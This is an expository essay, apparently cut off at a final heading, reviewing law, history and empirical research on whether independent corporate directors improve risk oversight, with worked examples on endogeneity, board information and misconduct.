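# Do independent directors improve corporate risk oversight? The evidence and what it means for AI companies

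## What independent directors are and how boards oversee risk

An independent director, often called an outside director, is a board member who does not work for the company and has no other material tie to it. Independent directors now fill most board seats at large American companies, and lawmakers, stock exchanges and investors count on them to restrain executives who take too much risk or run the company for their own benefit. Similarly, OpenAI relies on the members of its nonprofit board, and Anthropic on the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, to weigh catastrophic risk alongside commercial success. How well outsiders can do this depends on what they know, who picks them, what motivates them and whose interests they serve.

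### What a board does, and who stands to lose

Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law sets the basic rules for their boards. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board either manages the company or directs the people who do, and at sizeable companies it directs. The board hires the chief executive, sets the top salaries, approves the biggest deals and leaves the rest to the executives. Directors usually have one vote each, and a majority of those present at a meeting decides. Boards in the S&P 500, an index of 500 of the largest US listed companies, meet only 7.1 times a year on average, according to the search firm Spencer Stuart's (2025) review of the companies' annual filings.

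Shareholders elect the directors, normally at an annual meeting that the Delaware Code requires. In most years the board's own nominating committee nominates as many candidates as there are seats, and nobody runs against them. Delaware's default rule is plurality voting, so in an uncontested election any votes in favor are enough to win, however many shareholders withhold theirs (Reder 2009, *Election of Directors*). Many large companies have since tightened this rule. Spencer Stuart found that 88% of S&P 500 boards require a director who fails to win a majority to offer a resignation, though the board can generally turn the offer down.

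In principle, holders of a majority of the shares can remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. The main exception is a "classified" board, whose members serve staggered terms of up to three years. Shareholders can remove these directors only for cause, unless the company's charter says otherwise. About one in nine S&P 500 boards has three-year terms.

These oversight arrangements exist because the owners of a big listed company are scattered. *Corporate Governance since the Managerial Capitalism Era* attributes the core governance risk in the United States to inattentive or self-serving executives, whom no single investor is likely to have the means to control. Executives, shareholders and the other parties with a stake in the company do not all want it to take the same amount of risk.

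A hypothetical example shows why. A company has assets worth $100 million and owes its lenders $80 million, which leaves $20 million for the shareholders. The executives can stake everything on a project that is equally likely to turn the assets into $160 million or $20 million. The average outcome is $90 million, so the project destroys value, but the shareholders still gain on average. If it succeeds, they keep $80 million after paying the debt, and if it fails, they get nothing and owe nothing. Their average is $40 million, double what they had. The shareholders gain at the expense of the lenders, who get $80 million if the project succeeds and $20 million if it fails, an average of $50 million. If failure also poisoned a river, none of these figures would include the harm to people downstream.

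Shareholders can spread their money over hundreds of companies, so one failure does them little harm. A chief executive has one job and often keeps a large part of a personal fortune in the same company. That can make executives more cautious than shareholders would like, or less cautious if they are paid in options that gain a lot of value when a gamble succeeds. Directors' exposure is somewhere in between. The average S&P 500 director who was not an employee earned $336,352 in 2025, and about three quarters of boards paid part of this in shares. A director also has a reputation and perhaps other board seats to protect.

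### The exchange tests

The working definition of independence comes from the stock exchanges. The NYSE (New York Stock Exchange) requires a majority of independent directors on the board of every company that lists its ordinary shares there, with exemptions for some, such as foreign companies and those in which one person or group controls more than half the votes. No director counts as independent until the board itself has found that he or she has "no material relationship" with the company. The board therefore judges its own colleagues. It has wide discretion in one direction only, because certain ties rule a director out whatever the board thinks:

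- The director has worked for the company within the last three years, or a close relative has been one of its executive officers in that time.
- The director or a close relative has received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of the last three years, leaving aside board fees and pensions.
- The director works for the company's auditor, or has certain other recent or family ties to it.
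- The director or a close relative has, within three years, been an executive at another company while one of this company's current executives sat on the committee that set pay there.
- The director works for a business that trades with the company, or a close relative is an executive there, and the payments in any of the last three years exceeded $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater.

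Nasdaq, the other main US exchange, uses the same two-step structure. According to FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final Nasdaq Corporate Governance Standards*, the board must affirmatively find each director independent and may not waive the list of disqualifying ties.

Neither list mentions shares, so a director can own a large part of the company and still qualify as independent. The exchanges intend this. The NYSE says its concern is independence from management, so even a significant holding does not by itself disqualify a director. FindLaw's *Director Independence* explains that the board exists to monitor managers on behalf of the owners, which makes an owner a natural choice for the job. The same article suggests asking from whom and for what purpose a director should be independent before calling anyone independent. These questions are useful because a director who is independent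 of the chief executive may still have a strong financial interest in the share price.

Being financially disinterested is a stricter condition than being independent. It means holding no shares and drawing no pay that depends on the company's results. (Delaware's statute uses "disinterested director" more narrowly, for a director with no stake in the particular deal before the board.) Expertise is a third property, and a director can have both of the others without it. Five imaginary directors of a chemical company illustrate different combinations of the three, assuming none has ties beyond those given.

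| Director | Independent under the exchange test | Financially disinterested | Expert in the plant's hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture investor who owns 15% of the shares | Yes | No | No |
| Partner in the company's audit firm, with no shares | No | Yes | No |
| Engineer who left the company last year and sold all her shares | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retired judge who takes a flat cash fee | Yes | Yes | No |
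| University toxicologist whom the company pays partly in shares | Yes | No | Yes |

The engineer is probably the person most likely to spot a dangerous plant, but she won't count as independent under the rules for another two years. The rules require only financial expertise, so a chemical company can comply without any director who understands chemistry. Every member of the audit committee, the group of directors that checks the accounts, must be able to read them, and one must have a background in accounting or financial management.

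The test also misses friendships and shared social circles. In the *Oracle* case of 2003, a Delaware court considered the independence of two professors on the software company's board who were investigating people connected with the company. According to FindLaw, the professors seemed unquestionably independent under the exchange rules, but the court found that they were not independent because both had significant ties to the people under investigation.

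Delaware has since moved towards the exchanges' view. Amendments in 2025 wrote standards of independence into the statute, and the state's supreme court upheld them in February 2026, as Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Section 144 Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) reports. Courts now apply a heightened presumption that a director is independent if a listed company's board has found so under exchange rules. *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144 and Applies Heightened Presumption* (Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues, 2026) describes the first ruling to apply it, from June 2026. A shareholder had objected to a grant of shares to a company's founder and chairman, and pointed to the directors' ties with him, which according to Reed Smith included seats on the same boards and joint investments in professional sports teams. The judge held that the ties were not material enough.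 It is hard to say whether the Oracle professors would be found to lack independence today, but a shareholder would find it harder to prove.

### How outsiders came to fill the board

*The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005* (Gordon, 2007), the standard history of how boards became more independent, describes a typical board around 1950 as a mix of the company's senior officers, a few outsiders with close business ties, such as its banker or lawyer, and some nominally independent members whom the chief executive had handpicked. Gordon estimates that independent directors held about 20% of seats at large public companies in 1950 and about 75% in 2005. He combined several studies because none covers the whole period, and he thinks the 1950 figure is probably too high. The count of insiders is firmer. In a sample of 81 mostly large companies that survived from 1935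 to 2000, insiders' share of seats fell from 49% in 1950 to 41% in 1970, 26% in 1990 and 16% in 2000.

The term "independent director" came into use in corporate governance only in the 1970s. Until then people spoke of inside and outside directors, and as late as 1962 the NYSE counted anyone outside management as an outsider. Then the Penn Central railroad collapsed, and investigators uncovered bribery and illegal campaign contributions at many companies. Reformers concluded that boards, which had mostly advised executives, should monitor them, and that the company's own lawyer was a poor choice of monitor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets, surveyed boards in 1978 and 1979 and found that nearly 30% of the "outside" directors had ties to the company.

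After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, director independence went from good practice to a legal requirement. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires listed companies to have an audit committee made up only of independent directors. The same year, the NYSE proposed its rule that a majority of directors be independent, telling the SEC that its new standards would help to restore investor confidence. The SEC approved the NYSE and Nasdaq rules in 2003. Economists later used these rules as a natural experiment, since they changed boards for reasons unrelated to any one company's prospects. By 2025 the average S&P 500 board had 10.7 members, 9.2 of them independent, and the chief executive was the only non-independent director on 65% of boards. Kim and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Season 2026*, expect the custom of giving the chief executive a seat to limit any further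 rise in the independent share.

Gordon argues that the shift to independent directors happened because companies came to see raising shareholder value as their purpose, and outsiders, who were less attached to management's plans, were better placed to insist on it. The risk that outsiders would know too little became less of a worry, in his account, as disclosure rules improved and stock prices became more informative, because directors could judge executives by the stock price without knowing the business from within. This seems plausible for ordinary performance, but much less so for dangers that the company has not disclosed or whose harm would fall on people other than shareholders, because the stock price will reflect little of either.

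### From a warning to a decision

Boards do much of their work in committees. The NYSE requires audit, executive pay and nominating committees, all made up of independent directors. Nearly half of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad stock index, had three committees or fewer, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025). A separate risk committee is rare outside finance. Spencer Stuart found one at 57% of financial companies in the S&P 500, but at 11% of all companies in the index and 1% of information technology companies. Committees for environment, health and safety are common in energy and utilities but almost absent in information technology.

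The audit committee usually oversees risk, and NYSE rules require fairly little of it. The chief executive and senior managers are responsible for assessing and managing risk. The committee must discuss the policies that govern how they do this, and should discuss the company's major financial risks. The rules allow a board to do more about non-financial risks, such as an unsafe plant, but don't require it.

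Oversight can prevent a disaster only if several steps succeed in order. Someone inside the company, such as an engineer at the chemical plant who finds that a pressure relief valve sticks, must notice the danger and report it upward. The board must then hear the report, understand it, judge it against some goal, and act. Most research on boards addresses only one or two of these steps, which is a reason to consider them separately. A board that is excellent at acting on reports can still fail to prevent a disaster if nobody notices the danger. Independence can help or hurt at every step.

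Noticing a problem is the step where outside directors can directly help least. They are not at the plant and would not recognize a bad valve if they were. But they can pay people to look for problems, such as inspectors who do not answer to the plant manager, and they may do so more willingly than an executive whose own budget and record are at stake. An insider on the board who once ran the plant might know to ask about the valves without needing an inspector's report.

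The report then has to pass through several layers of managers, each with some reason to soften it. If the chief executive is the only insider on the board, he or she may be the only director who has heard of the problem. This gap between what executives and outside directors know is called the information disadvantage, and removing insiders from the board can widen it. Executives may also tell a board less if they fear it. The rules give boards some ways to get information without relying on executives. The audit committee must meet the internal auditors without management present, and federal rules require it to set up a channel for anonymous complaints from employees, though the channel only has to cover accounting and auditing, not problems with valves.

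Even when news of a safety problem reaches the board, it may be a single line on page 140 of the board papers. A director who knows process safety will notice it, but a retired judge may not, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. But a director new to the industry sometimes asks a basic question that everyone else in it stopped asking years ago.

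Next the board has to decide how much the danger matters, which depends on what it is trying to achieve. Shutting the plant for a month costs money now. Leaving it open will probably cost nothing, but there is a small chance of an explosion, and lenders, workers and neighbors would bear part of the damage. Independence from management does very little to determine how a director weighs these outcomes. A director who thinks only of the shareholders, or who owns 15% of the shares, could fully understand the risk and still vote to keep the plant running.

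The case for independent directors is strongest when the board has to act on a risk. A chief executive who has promised investors a good quarter may resist a shutdown, and a subordinate who sits on the board is badly placed to overrule him. If nine of the eleven directors are outsiders, they have the votes to order the shutdown and to dismiss him if he refuses. They may still hesitate, because some of them probably owe their seats to him and the board would immediately need somebody else to run the company.

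## Does independence matter on average? How researchers test it and what they find

To test whether independent directors help, hundreds of studies have compared the profits, share prices, fraud and fines of companies that have many of them with those of companies that have few. A correlation in these studies doesn't necessarily show an effect, because companies choose their own boards, often for reasons that also affect their results. This problem, which economists call endogeneity, can make a helpful board look harmful.

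### Why a simple comparison misleads

In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, 100 are healthy and earn 10% a year on their assets, and 100 are troubled and earn 2%. An independent majority on the board adds one percentage point to either return. Investors press troubled companies harder to appoint new directors, so 80 of the troubled companies have an independent majority, but only 20 of the healthy ones do.

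| | With an independent majority | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy companies | 20 companies earning 11% | 80 companies earning 10% |
| Troubled companies | 80 companies earning 3% | 20 companies earning 2% |
| Average of all 100 | 4.6% | 8.4% |

Independent boards help every company that has one, yet those companies earn 3.8 points less on average than the rest. Anyone who knew which companies were troubled could get the right answer by comparing troubled companies with each other and healthy companies with each other. But much of what makes a company troubled, such as a mediocre chief executive, does not appear in any database.

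Real companies seem to behave somewhat like these. A model by the economists Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) treats the makeup of the board as the result of bargaining, in which a chief executive with a poor record has to accept more independent directors than one with a good record. Consistent with this, Wintoki, Linck and Netter (2012), in *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance*, found that boards were more independent where past performance had been worse. According to *Board Governance and Investment Sensitivity to Stock Price*, companies that do well are likely to appoint directors who are not independent, because good results give the chief executive more influence over nominations.

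### Comparing a company with itself

One remedy is to follow each company over time and check whether it does better in the years when its board is more independent. Economists call this a fixed-effects method because it removes every difference between companies that stays fixed, such as consistently good management. It would give the right answer for the 200 companies above if some of them changed their boards and the troubled ones remained troubled throughout.

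Fixed-effects methods go wrong when a company's fortunes change. Suppose a company earns 8% for two years and then 2% in an unlucky third year. It responds by appointing several independent directors, who do nothing. Its luck returns, and it earns 8% a year for the next three years. The average was 6% before the appointments and 8% after them, so a fixed-effects method wrongly attributes the two-point rise to the directors.

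Wintoki and colleagues wrote down a model that allows for both problems:

performance this year = κ × past performance + β × board structure + γ × other traits + η + ε

Here η stands for everything permanent about the company, ε for this year's surprises, and β for the effect of the board, which researchers want to estimate. A simple comparison accounts for neither η nor past performance. Fixed effects remove η but usually leave out past performance. The dynamic panel method, which Wintoki and colleagues recommend, accounts for both. It uses changes from one year to the next, so that η cancels out, and predicts recent changes in the board from older records of the company's board and profits. A surprise in this year's profits cannot have influenced the board several years ago, so the predicted changes should be free of reverse causation.

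Wintoki and colleagues tried all these methods on data from 6,000 companies between 1991 and 2003. Companies with more independent boards performed worse in the simple comparison and better with fixed effects, but the dynamic method showed no statistically significant relation. Adding past performance to the simple comparison shrank the estimated effect of independence by more than 90%, which suggests that most of the apparent harm came from troubled companies changing their boards.

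The paper acknowledges that the method's estimate will still be wrong if something unrecorded, such as a new strategy, changes over time and affects both the board and profits. In its simulations, the standard checks could miss a bias of up to about 25%. Old records may also predict recent changes poorly. The paper describes natural experiments, in which an outside event changes the board, as the "gold standard", but such events are rare.

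### Profits and company value

Most older studies are simple comparisons, and several teams have pooled them in meta-analyses. These report a correlation between −1 and 1, where zero means no relation. The most influential, by Dalton and colleagues in 1998, covered 159 samples and 40,160 observations. It found a correlation of 0.023 between outside directors and financial performance, according to Solarino and Boyd's *Board of director effectiveness and informal institutions* (2023). With a correlation that small, differences between boards would account for about 0.05% of the differences in performance. Solarino and Boyd's own meta-analysis covers 86 articles, 40 countries and 474,349 observations, and finds a correlation of −0.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

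The correlations in Solarino and Boyd's data vary widely, typically differing from the average by about 0.11 in either direction, far more than chance would produce. Independence was associated with better results in countries where people attach more importance to family, community and religion. Solarino and Boyd also tested five measures of independence separately. Only one gave a significant result, and it counted against independence, since companies performed somewhat better when they had more directors with personal or business ties to the company.

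Another much-cited study, by Bhagat and Black (2002), also found no evidence that independence improves performance. Masulis and Zhang (2018), in *How Valuable are Independent Directors?*, list it among the studies that found no relation between the two, while Wintoki and colleagues list it among those that found a negative one. Bhagat and Black also found that boards tended to be more independent after poor performance, as in the imaginary companies above.

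Pooling studies doesn't remove endogeneity, because an average of misleading correlations is still misleading. But the dynamic method gives the same result, so it seems unlikely that having more independent directors greatly increases profits at the average company.

Boards can still matter even if independence shows no average link to performance. If every company already had about as many independent directors as suited it, companies with many and companies with few would do equally well, even though a forced change might hurt any of them. Gains at some companies could also cancel out losses at others. Duchin and colleagues (2010), for instance, found that adding independent directors lowers performance where outsiders find it hard to learn about the company.

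Evidence from changes in the law is more favorable. Fauver, Hung and colleagues (2017), in *Board reforms and firm value*, studied reforms in 41 countries with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in companies affected by a reform with the change over the same period in unaffected companies. Company values rose after the reforms. Rules on independent boards and audit committees drove the increase, while rules separating the roles of chairman and chief executive did not. Companies in many of these countries presumably started with few independent directors, and the first few may add much more value than later ones. That would explain how reforms could raise values around the world while differences in independence among today's American boards, nearly all of which have an independent majority, matter little.

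### Fraud and other violations

Independent directors are meant more to prevent wrongdoing than to raise profits. *Board Independence and Corporate Misconduct* (Neville, Byron and colleagues, 2019) pooled 135 studies from more than 20 countries, covering nearly 80,000 companies. It counted accounting fraud, breaches of regulations, price-fixing and behavior that led to class-action lawsuits as misconduct. Companies with more independent boards generally had less of it. The relation was strongest for independent audit committees. For the board as a whole, it was weaker in countries with more corruption.

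The relation between board independence and misconduct is small. White's article *Study: Board Independence Protects Firms from Corporate Misconduct* describes it as about twice as large as the relation others have found between independence and performance. The article comes from Lehigh University, where two of the study's authors work. If the correlation with performance is 0.02 or 0.03, the correlation with misconduct would be roughly −0.05.

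Soltes (2019) found that a listed US company has a 23% chance of a sanction in any given year. If half of all companies had highly independent boards, a correlation of −0.05 would mean that authorities sanction about 21% of those companies each year and 25% of the rest. This difference is nearly useless for predicting whether a particular company will break the law. But if independence causes the difference, making the other boards highly independent would prevent about one in six of their companies' sanctions, a worthwhile benefit from a change that costs little.

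By contrast, a large American study found that companies with a higher share of independent directors had more violations and paid larger penalties between 2007 and 2019. In *Internal Governance Mechanisms and Corporate Misconduct*, Eugster, Kowalewski and Spiewanowski (2022) matched the boards of 2,844 listed non-financial companies with Violation Tracker, a database of penalties. The pattern held after they allowed for size, industry, profitability and debt.

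Reverse causation probably explains part of the conflict. Eugster and colleagues compared companies with one another rather than each company with itself over time. They also found more violations at companies whose boards met more often, had better attendance or had a committee for social responsibility. Attending meetings is unlikely to cause violations, and it is more likely that companies in trouble hold more meetings and overhaul their boards. Eugster and colleagues suggest this explanation for the committees. The data show when a company was penalized, not when it broke the law. If a company broke the law, brought in independent directors and then paid the fine, the violation would count against the new board. The researchers found similar, though weaker, results for penalties up to three years after they measured the board, but investigations can take longer.

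The two studies may also measure different things. Most violations in the American data concern safety, employment or the environment. Eugster and colleagues found no relation between board independence and financial offenses such as accounting fraud and tax evasion. They note that earlier research usually looked at a single type of misconduct, such as accounting or securities offenses, so the average of those studies may mostly describe financial wrongdoing. Boards could plausibly be better at preventing that, since financial expertise is the only kind that the exchange rules require.

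Another complication is that databases contain only the misconduct that came to light, so a board that uncovers a problem and reports it to the authorities will look worse in the data than one that never finds out.

Both studies find less misconduct where audit committees are more independent. The American result needs some care, because the law already required listed companies to have fully independent audit committees before 2007. The companies in the data without one were either unusual or counted as exceptions only because the study defined independence more strictly. The evidence that independent audit committees reduce financial misconduct is still reasonably good, and much stronger than the evidence that independent boards reduce safety or environmental violations.

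### When a director dies or is distracted

A fatal heart attack removes a director for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. If the share price then falls, investors presumably valued the director. Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The value of independent directors*, used this idea to study directors' sudden deaths at US companies between 1994 and 2007. An early draft, Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen (2008), *The Value of Independent Directors*, describes how they searched more than 5,000 newspaper articles and 2,000 company filings and identified 698 directors who had died. They kept deaths from heart attacks, strokes, accidents and other sudden causes, and dropped deaths from cancer and other illnesses that investors might already have known about. Then they measured how far each company's share price moved beyond what the market's overall movement would predict.

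The published study covers 229 sudden deaths, including those of 108 independent directors. After an independent director died, the share price fell by 0.85% on average, or about $35 million for a company of average size, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011). The loss was larger if the director had chaired the board, sat on the audit committee or held the swing vote. If the current chief executive had appointed the director, the price reaction was 1.8 percentage points more favorable, which suggests that investors saw little value in such directors. *Powerful Independent Directors* found that the sudden deaths of well-connected independent directors reduced company value significantly, while the deaths of other independent directors did not.

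It is less clear that investors valued independence itself. In the early draft, the share price fell by 0.87% after an independent director died and by 0.53% after an insider died. The two drops are not far apart, though the one for insiders was not statistically significant. The published version has a better test, which compares how different companies' shares reacted to the death of the same person, using directors who sat on several boards. This holds ability constant, and independence still had value, at least to shareholders.

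Masulis and Zhang studied distracted independent directors at companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, from 2000 to 2013. They counted a director as distracted if he or she had a serious illness or injury, won a major award, or faced an upheaval at another company, such as a merger or a fraud investigation. About 22% of independent directors were distracted in a typical year. Distracted directors were 1.2 percentage points more likely to miss at least a quarter of board meetings, and more likely to leave the board unexpectedly within two years.

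Companies did worse while their independent directors were distracted. When the share of independent directors who were distracted rose by one standard deviation, a typical increase, company value fell and return on assets dropped by 2.9% of its median level. A company earning 5% on its assets would earn about 4.85% instead. Accounting quality suffered mainly when the distracted directors sat on the audit committee, and acquisitions turned out worse mainly when the distracted directors had acquisition experience. Distraction among outside directors with ties to the company had no significant effect.

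Trouble at another company might reflect a downturn that affects both companies, or a director who is bad at the job everywhere. But the results were consistent when the analysis included only illnesses, injuries and awards, and separately when it included only personal distractions and events that did not reflect poor performance. This makes the study fairly persuasive evidence that independent directors' attention is worth something to shareholders, but it doesn't show that a board with nine independent directors would gain from a tenth. The deaths and distractions show what happens when an existing board loses a director or some of a director's attention, so these findings are consistent with an average correlation of zero between independence and performance.

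### Volatility, hedging and crashes

Fewer studies look at risk directly. Jiraporn and Lee's *How Do Independent Directors Affect Corporate Risk-Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) compares companies that had to add independent directors to reach a majority, under the American reforms that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, with companies that already had a majority. Relative to the companies that already complied, share-price volatility fell by about 25% at those that had to change, and the company-specific part of that volatility fell by about 13%.

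A fall of a quarter seems too large for a few new directors to have caused. If total volatility fell by more than the company-specific part, the part that the company shares with the whole market must have fallen by even more. A board can reduce that shared part, for example by borrowing less. But the market also became calmer after the crash of 2000 to 2002, and volatility would have fallen most at the companies most exposed to the market, whatever their boards did. The same reforms also tightened companies' internal controls. Litvak objects in *Defensive Management* that the act applied to all listed US companies, so a test within the United States cannot rule out other causes of a change in risk.

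Two other studies of reform point in the same direction. *Mandatory Governance Reform and Corporate Risk Management* shows that companies hedged more against swings in exchange rates after Sarbanes-Oxley, especially where the chief executive's incentives were more distorted. This is more convincing in one respect than a fall in volatility, because companies choose whether to hedge. Hu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Corporate board reforms around the world and stock price crash risk*, come closest to measuring tail risk, the risk of rare, very large losses. They found that the risk of a sudden collapse in a company's share price fell by about 13% after board reforms in 41 economies, and by more at companies where managers' interests had been further from those of shareholders. Both studies measure the effects of whole packages of reforms, so independence may explain only part of these changes.

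*Exploring the Next Level of Boardroom Independence* (Peliu, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) is newer but has a weaker design. It followed 223 non-financial companies in Western Europe from 2015 to 2024. Companies whose boards, audit committees and nominating committees were more independent had less volatile share prices, and those with more independent nominating committees also had less debt. But the study did not compare each company with itself over time, so the reason may simply be that large, stable companies have more independent boards.

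Other evidence suggests that independent directors sometimes increase risk. Chen and Bradley (2015), as summarized in *An Inverse Problem Study* (2017), found that independent directors set policies that make companies riskier. Independence reduced the cost of borrowing when credit was easy or the company had little debt, but raised it when credit was tight or debt was high. This would be expected if independent directors serve shareholders, who can gain from gambles at the lenders' expense when a company is heavily in debt. Lenders who expect such gambles charge more. Similarly, Adams (2009) found that financial companies that needed government rescue in the 2008 crisis had more independent boards than those that did not.

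## What outside directors can learn about the company

Independent directors may help some companies and hurt others, depending on how much they can learn about the company. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the accounting professor Wayne Guay estimated that independent directors spend four to six days a year on a company. They rely on the executives they oversee for most of their information.

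### Why a strict board may hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira 2005, final version published 2007) models a board that both advises the chief executive and can overrule him. First the owners choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns something about the projects open to the company and decides whether to tell the board. Next the board does its own investigation and decides how closely to monitor him. If the monitoring succeeds, the board imposes the project it prefers; otherwise the chief executive picks the project after hearing the board's advice.

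A chief executive who shares information with the board gets better advice, but he also makes the board more likely to overrule him. An independent board monitors more closely than a friendly one, so if the board is too independent, he keeps his information to himself. Owners may therefore do better with a friendlier board, which learns more from him because it interferes less.

The model fits some kinds of information better than others. A chief executive may well want the directors' opinion on entering a new market, but he probably doesn't want their advice on a faulty valve that he would rather not replace, so even a friendly board might not hear about it. The model also assumes that the board cannot punish him for staying silent, because directors may not know what information they need. This assumption is less accurate for a serious accident, which often leads to an investigation of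 who knew what.

Harris and Raviv (2005), in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, an early version of a 2008 article, ask whether insiders or outsiders should control the board. In their model the company has to choose the size of a project, and its profit is

profit = π₀ − (s − (a + p))²

Here π₀ is the most the company could earn, s is the project size it chooses, a is what insiders know about the best size, and p is what outsiders can work out with some effort. The best size is a + p. Insiders enjoy running a bigger project, so they prefer a + p + b, where b is their bias. If they know both a and p and make the decision, the company earns b² less than π₀. Outsiders don't have this bias, but they must decide without knowing all of a, because insiders who want a bigger project won't report it fully.

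For example, suppose insiders want a factory 10 units too large, which costs the company 10², or 100. Outsiders have no knowledge of their own and disbelieve everything they hear, so they choose the size that is right on average. If the best size is typically 20 units away from that average, outsider control costs 400, and the owners are better off leaving the decision to the insiders. If it is typically only 5 units away, outsider control costs 25, and the outsiders should decide. In the full model, outsiders do learn some information from the insiders, which helps the outsiders.

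Both models measure a board's performance mainly by what the owners gain. Neither includes harm to people who live near the factory, so the result that insiders should sometimes be in control doesn't apply to decisions about such harm.

Adding more outsiders may not help much either. Harris and Raviv assume that one informed outsider is enough, since outsiders share what they learn, but each makes less effort when there are more colleagues to rely on. If three outsiders each have a 50% chance of understanding a problem, the chance that at least one does is 88%, compared with 77% for nine outsiders who each have a 15% chance.

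Even uninformed outsiders can be useful if they have a veto. Harris and Raviv describe experiments by Gillette and colleagues (2003) in which informed insiders wanted every project approved, the average project lost money, and uninformed outsiders could block projects. In the vast majority of cases, only the good projects went ahead. Outsiders who expect the average project to be bad should block any project they have no reason to trust, so insiders lose their good projects too unless they help screen out the bad ones. A board could apply this to safety by refusing to approve a plant until someone has shown that it is safe. Executives would then gain nothing by staying silent.

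Baldenius, Meng and Qiu's *Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a newer model in which a friendly board communicates better with the chief executive and an aggressive board works harder to gather information itself. Owners should lean towards a friendly board if the chief executive is well informed and towards an aggressive one if not. For many physical dangers, the case of the poorly informed chief executive seems more relevant. If news of the valve never got past the plant manager, the chief executive can't pass it on to the board, however friendly the board is.

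### What a board should conclude from silence

Suppose a new product has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, the executives warn the board half the time, and they never give a false warning. If the board hears no warning, there is still about a 5% chance that the product is dangerous.

Out of 1,000 such products, 100 would be dangerous. The board would get a warning about 50 of them and hear nothing about the other 50. It would also hear nothing about the 900 safe products. So 50 of the 950 products that come without a warning are dangerous, or about 5%:

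0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.053

Hearing no warning should lower a board's estimate of the danger by only roughly half. A board that assumed every warning would reach it would conclude that there was none.

The difference matters when the board decides whether to pay for a check. If a dangerous product would do $100 million of harm, a board that hears nothing should still expect about $5.3 million of harm. A $1 million test is worth buying even if it catches only one dangerous product in five, but the trusting board would see no reason to buy it at any price.

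If executives fear the board and pass on only one warning in five, 80 of the 980 products without a warning are dangerous, or about 8%. A friendlier board wouldn't necessarily prevent more disasters. If it learns of 50 of the 100 dangerous products but stops only half of those, it prevents 25 disasters. A strict board that stops every dangerous product it learns of prevents 20 disasters if it learns of 20, and 30 if it learns of 30. The models don't show which case is more realistic, because that depends on how much executives actually hold back.

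### Where added outsiders helped and where they hurt

*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) tested whether the value of outside directors depends on how hard it is to learn about the company. Its main natural experiment was the Sarbanes-Oxley rule requiring fully independent audit committees. An early draft (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007) found that 36% of companies did not meet this requirement in 2000. Having to comply raised the share of outsiders on the whole board by about 11 percentage points. The researchers then compared changes in performance from 2000 to 2005 between companies that had to change their audit committees and companies that did not.

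To measure how hard it is for outsiders to get information about a company, the researchers used the forecasts of stock analysts, who are also outsiders. They treated information as harder to get when fewer analysts followed the company, when the analysts' profit forecasts disagreed more, and when the average forecast was further from the actual result. They ranked companies on each measure and averaged the ranks into an index.

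On average across all companies, adding independent directors had no significant effect. But *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) reports large effects in opposite directions at the two ends of the index. The table shows what happened when the share of independent directors rose by ten percentage points, or one seat on a board of ten.

| | Quarter of companies with the lowest information costs | Quarter with the highest |
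|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3 points higher | 1.7 points lower |
| Market value relative to the cost of replacing the company's assets | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8 points higher | 2.4 points lower |

The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. It is hard to see how changing who holds one board seat in ten could reduce a company's value by almost a sixth, and the 2007 draft estimated a loss about twice as large, 31%, at high-cost companies. Sarbanes-Oxley also tightened accounting rules in other ways. Companies that were hard to understand and had no independent audit committee may have had the most trouble with those rules, whoever sat on their boards.

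As Tung points out, directors can see much more than analysts, so a company that puzzles analysts may be clear enough to its board. Executives also influence the measure through the guidance they give analysts, and may even choose to be hard to understand. In Baldenius and Meng's model in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (2010), a chief executive can become harder to remove by picking complex projects that outsiders struggle to follow.

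The index is also a limited guide to risk oversight, because analysts forecast quarterly profits rather than physical dangers such as explosions. A chemical company with steady sales could score very low on information costs and still have a dangerous plant that no outsider knows about. The study is good evidence that outside directors' information affects their value to shareholders, but it provides little evidence about which companies' directors can spot physical dangers.

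Companies seem to have given little weight to information costs when choosing their boards. Tung cites an estimate that the share of independent directors was only 2.7% lower where these costs were highest than where they were lowest.

### Companies can become easier to understand

Duchin and colleagues treat the difficulty of learning about a company as fixed. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, asked whether it changes after outside directors join the board. They studied up to 1,849 companies before and after the 2003 NYSE and Nasdaq rules that required a majority of independent directors. About 30% of the companies lacked such a majority in 2000.

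The main measure was based on the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share. Traders widen this gap when they fear that the other side knows something they don't, so part of it reflects unequal information. That part shrank by about 6% when the proportion of independent directors rose by 18 percentage points, the typical increase. These companies also published profit forecasts more often, and more analysts followed them. Some of the improvement came before the new directors arrived, perhaps because good directors would not have joined a company they could not understand.

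The information disadvantage can therefore be reduced, but 6% is a modest gain from a large change in the board. Some executives may also have resisted being more open. Managers' forecasts became less precise after the rule where the managers were well entrenched, for example because they owned many shares or because many of the independent directors had joined during the current chief executive's tenure. The other measures of openness did not show this pattern.

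Managers who are more open about profits also won't necessarily be more open about trouble. Guay told Knowledge at Wharton that managers are a reasonable source of information in most situations, but that the board needs information most when managers have engaged in misconduct, and they won't hand it over then. A study of published forecasts and share trading can't show whether information about misconduct reached the board.

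### Too many seats and too many committees

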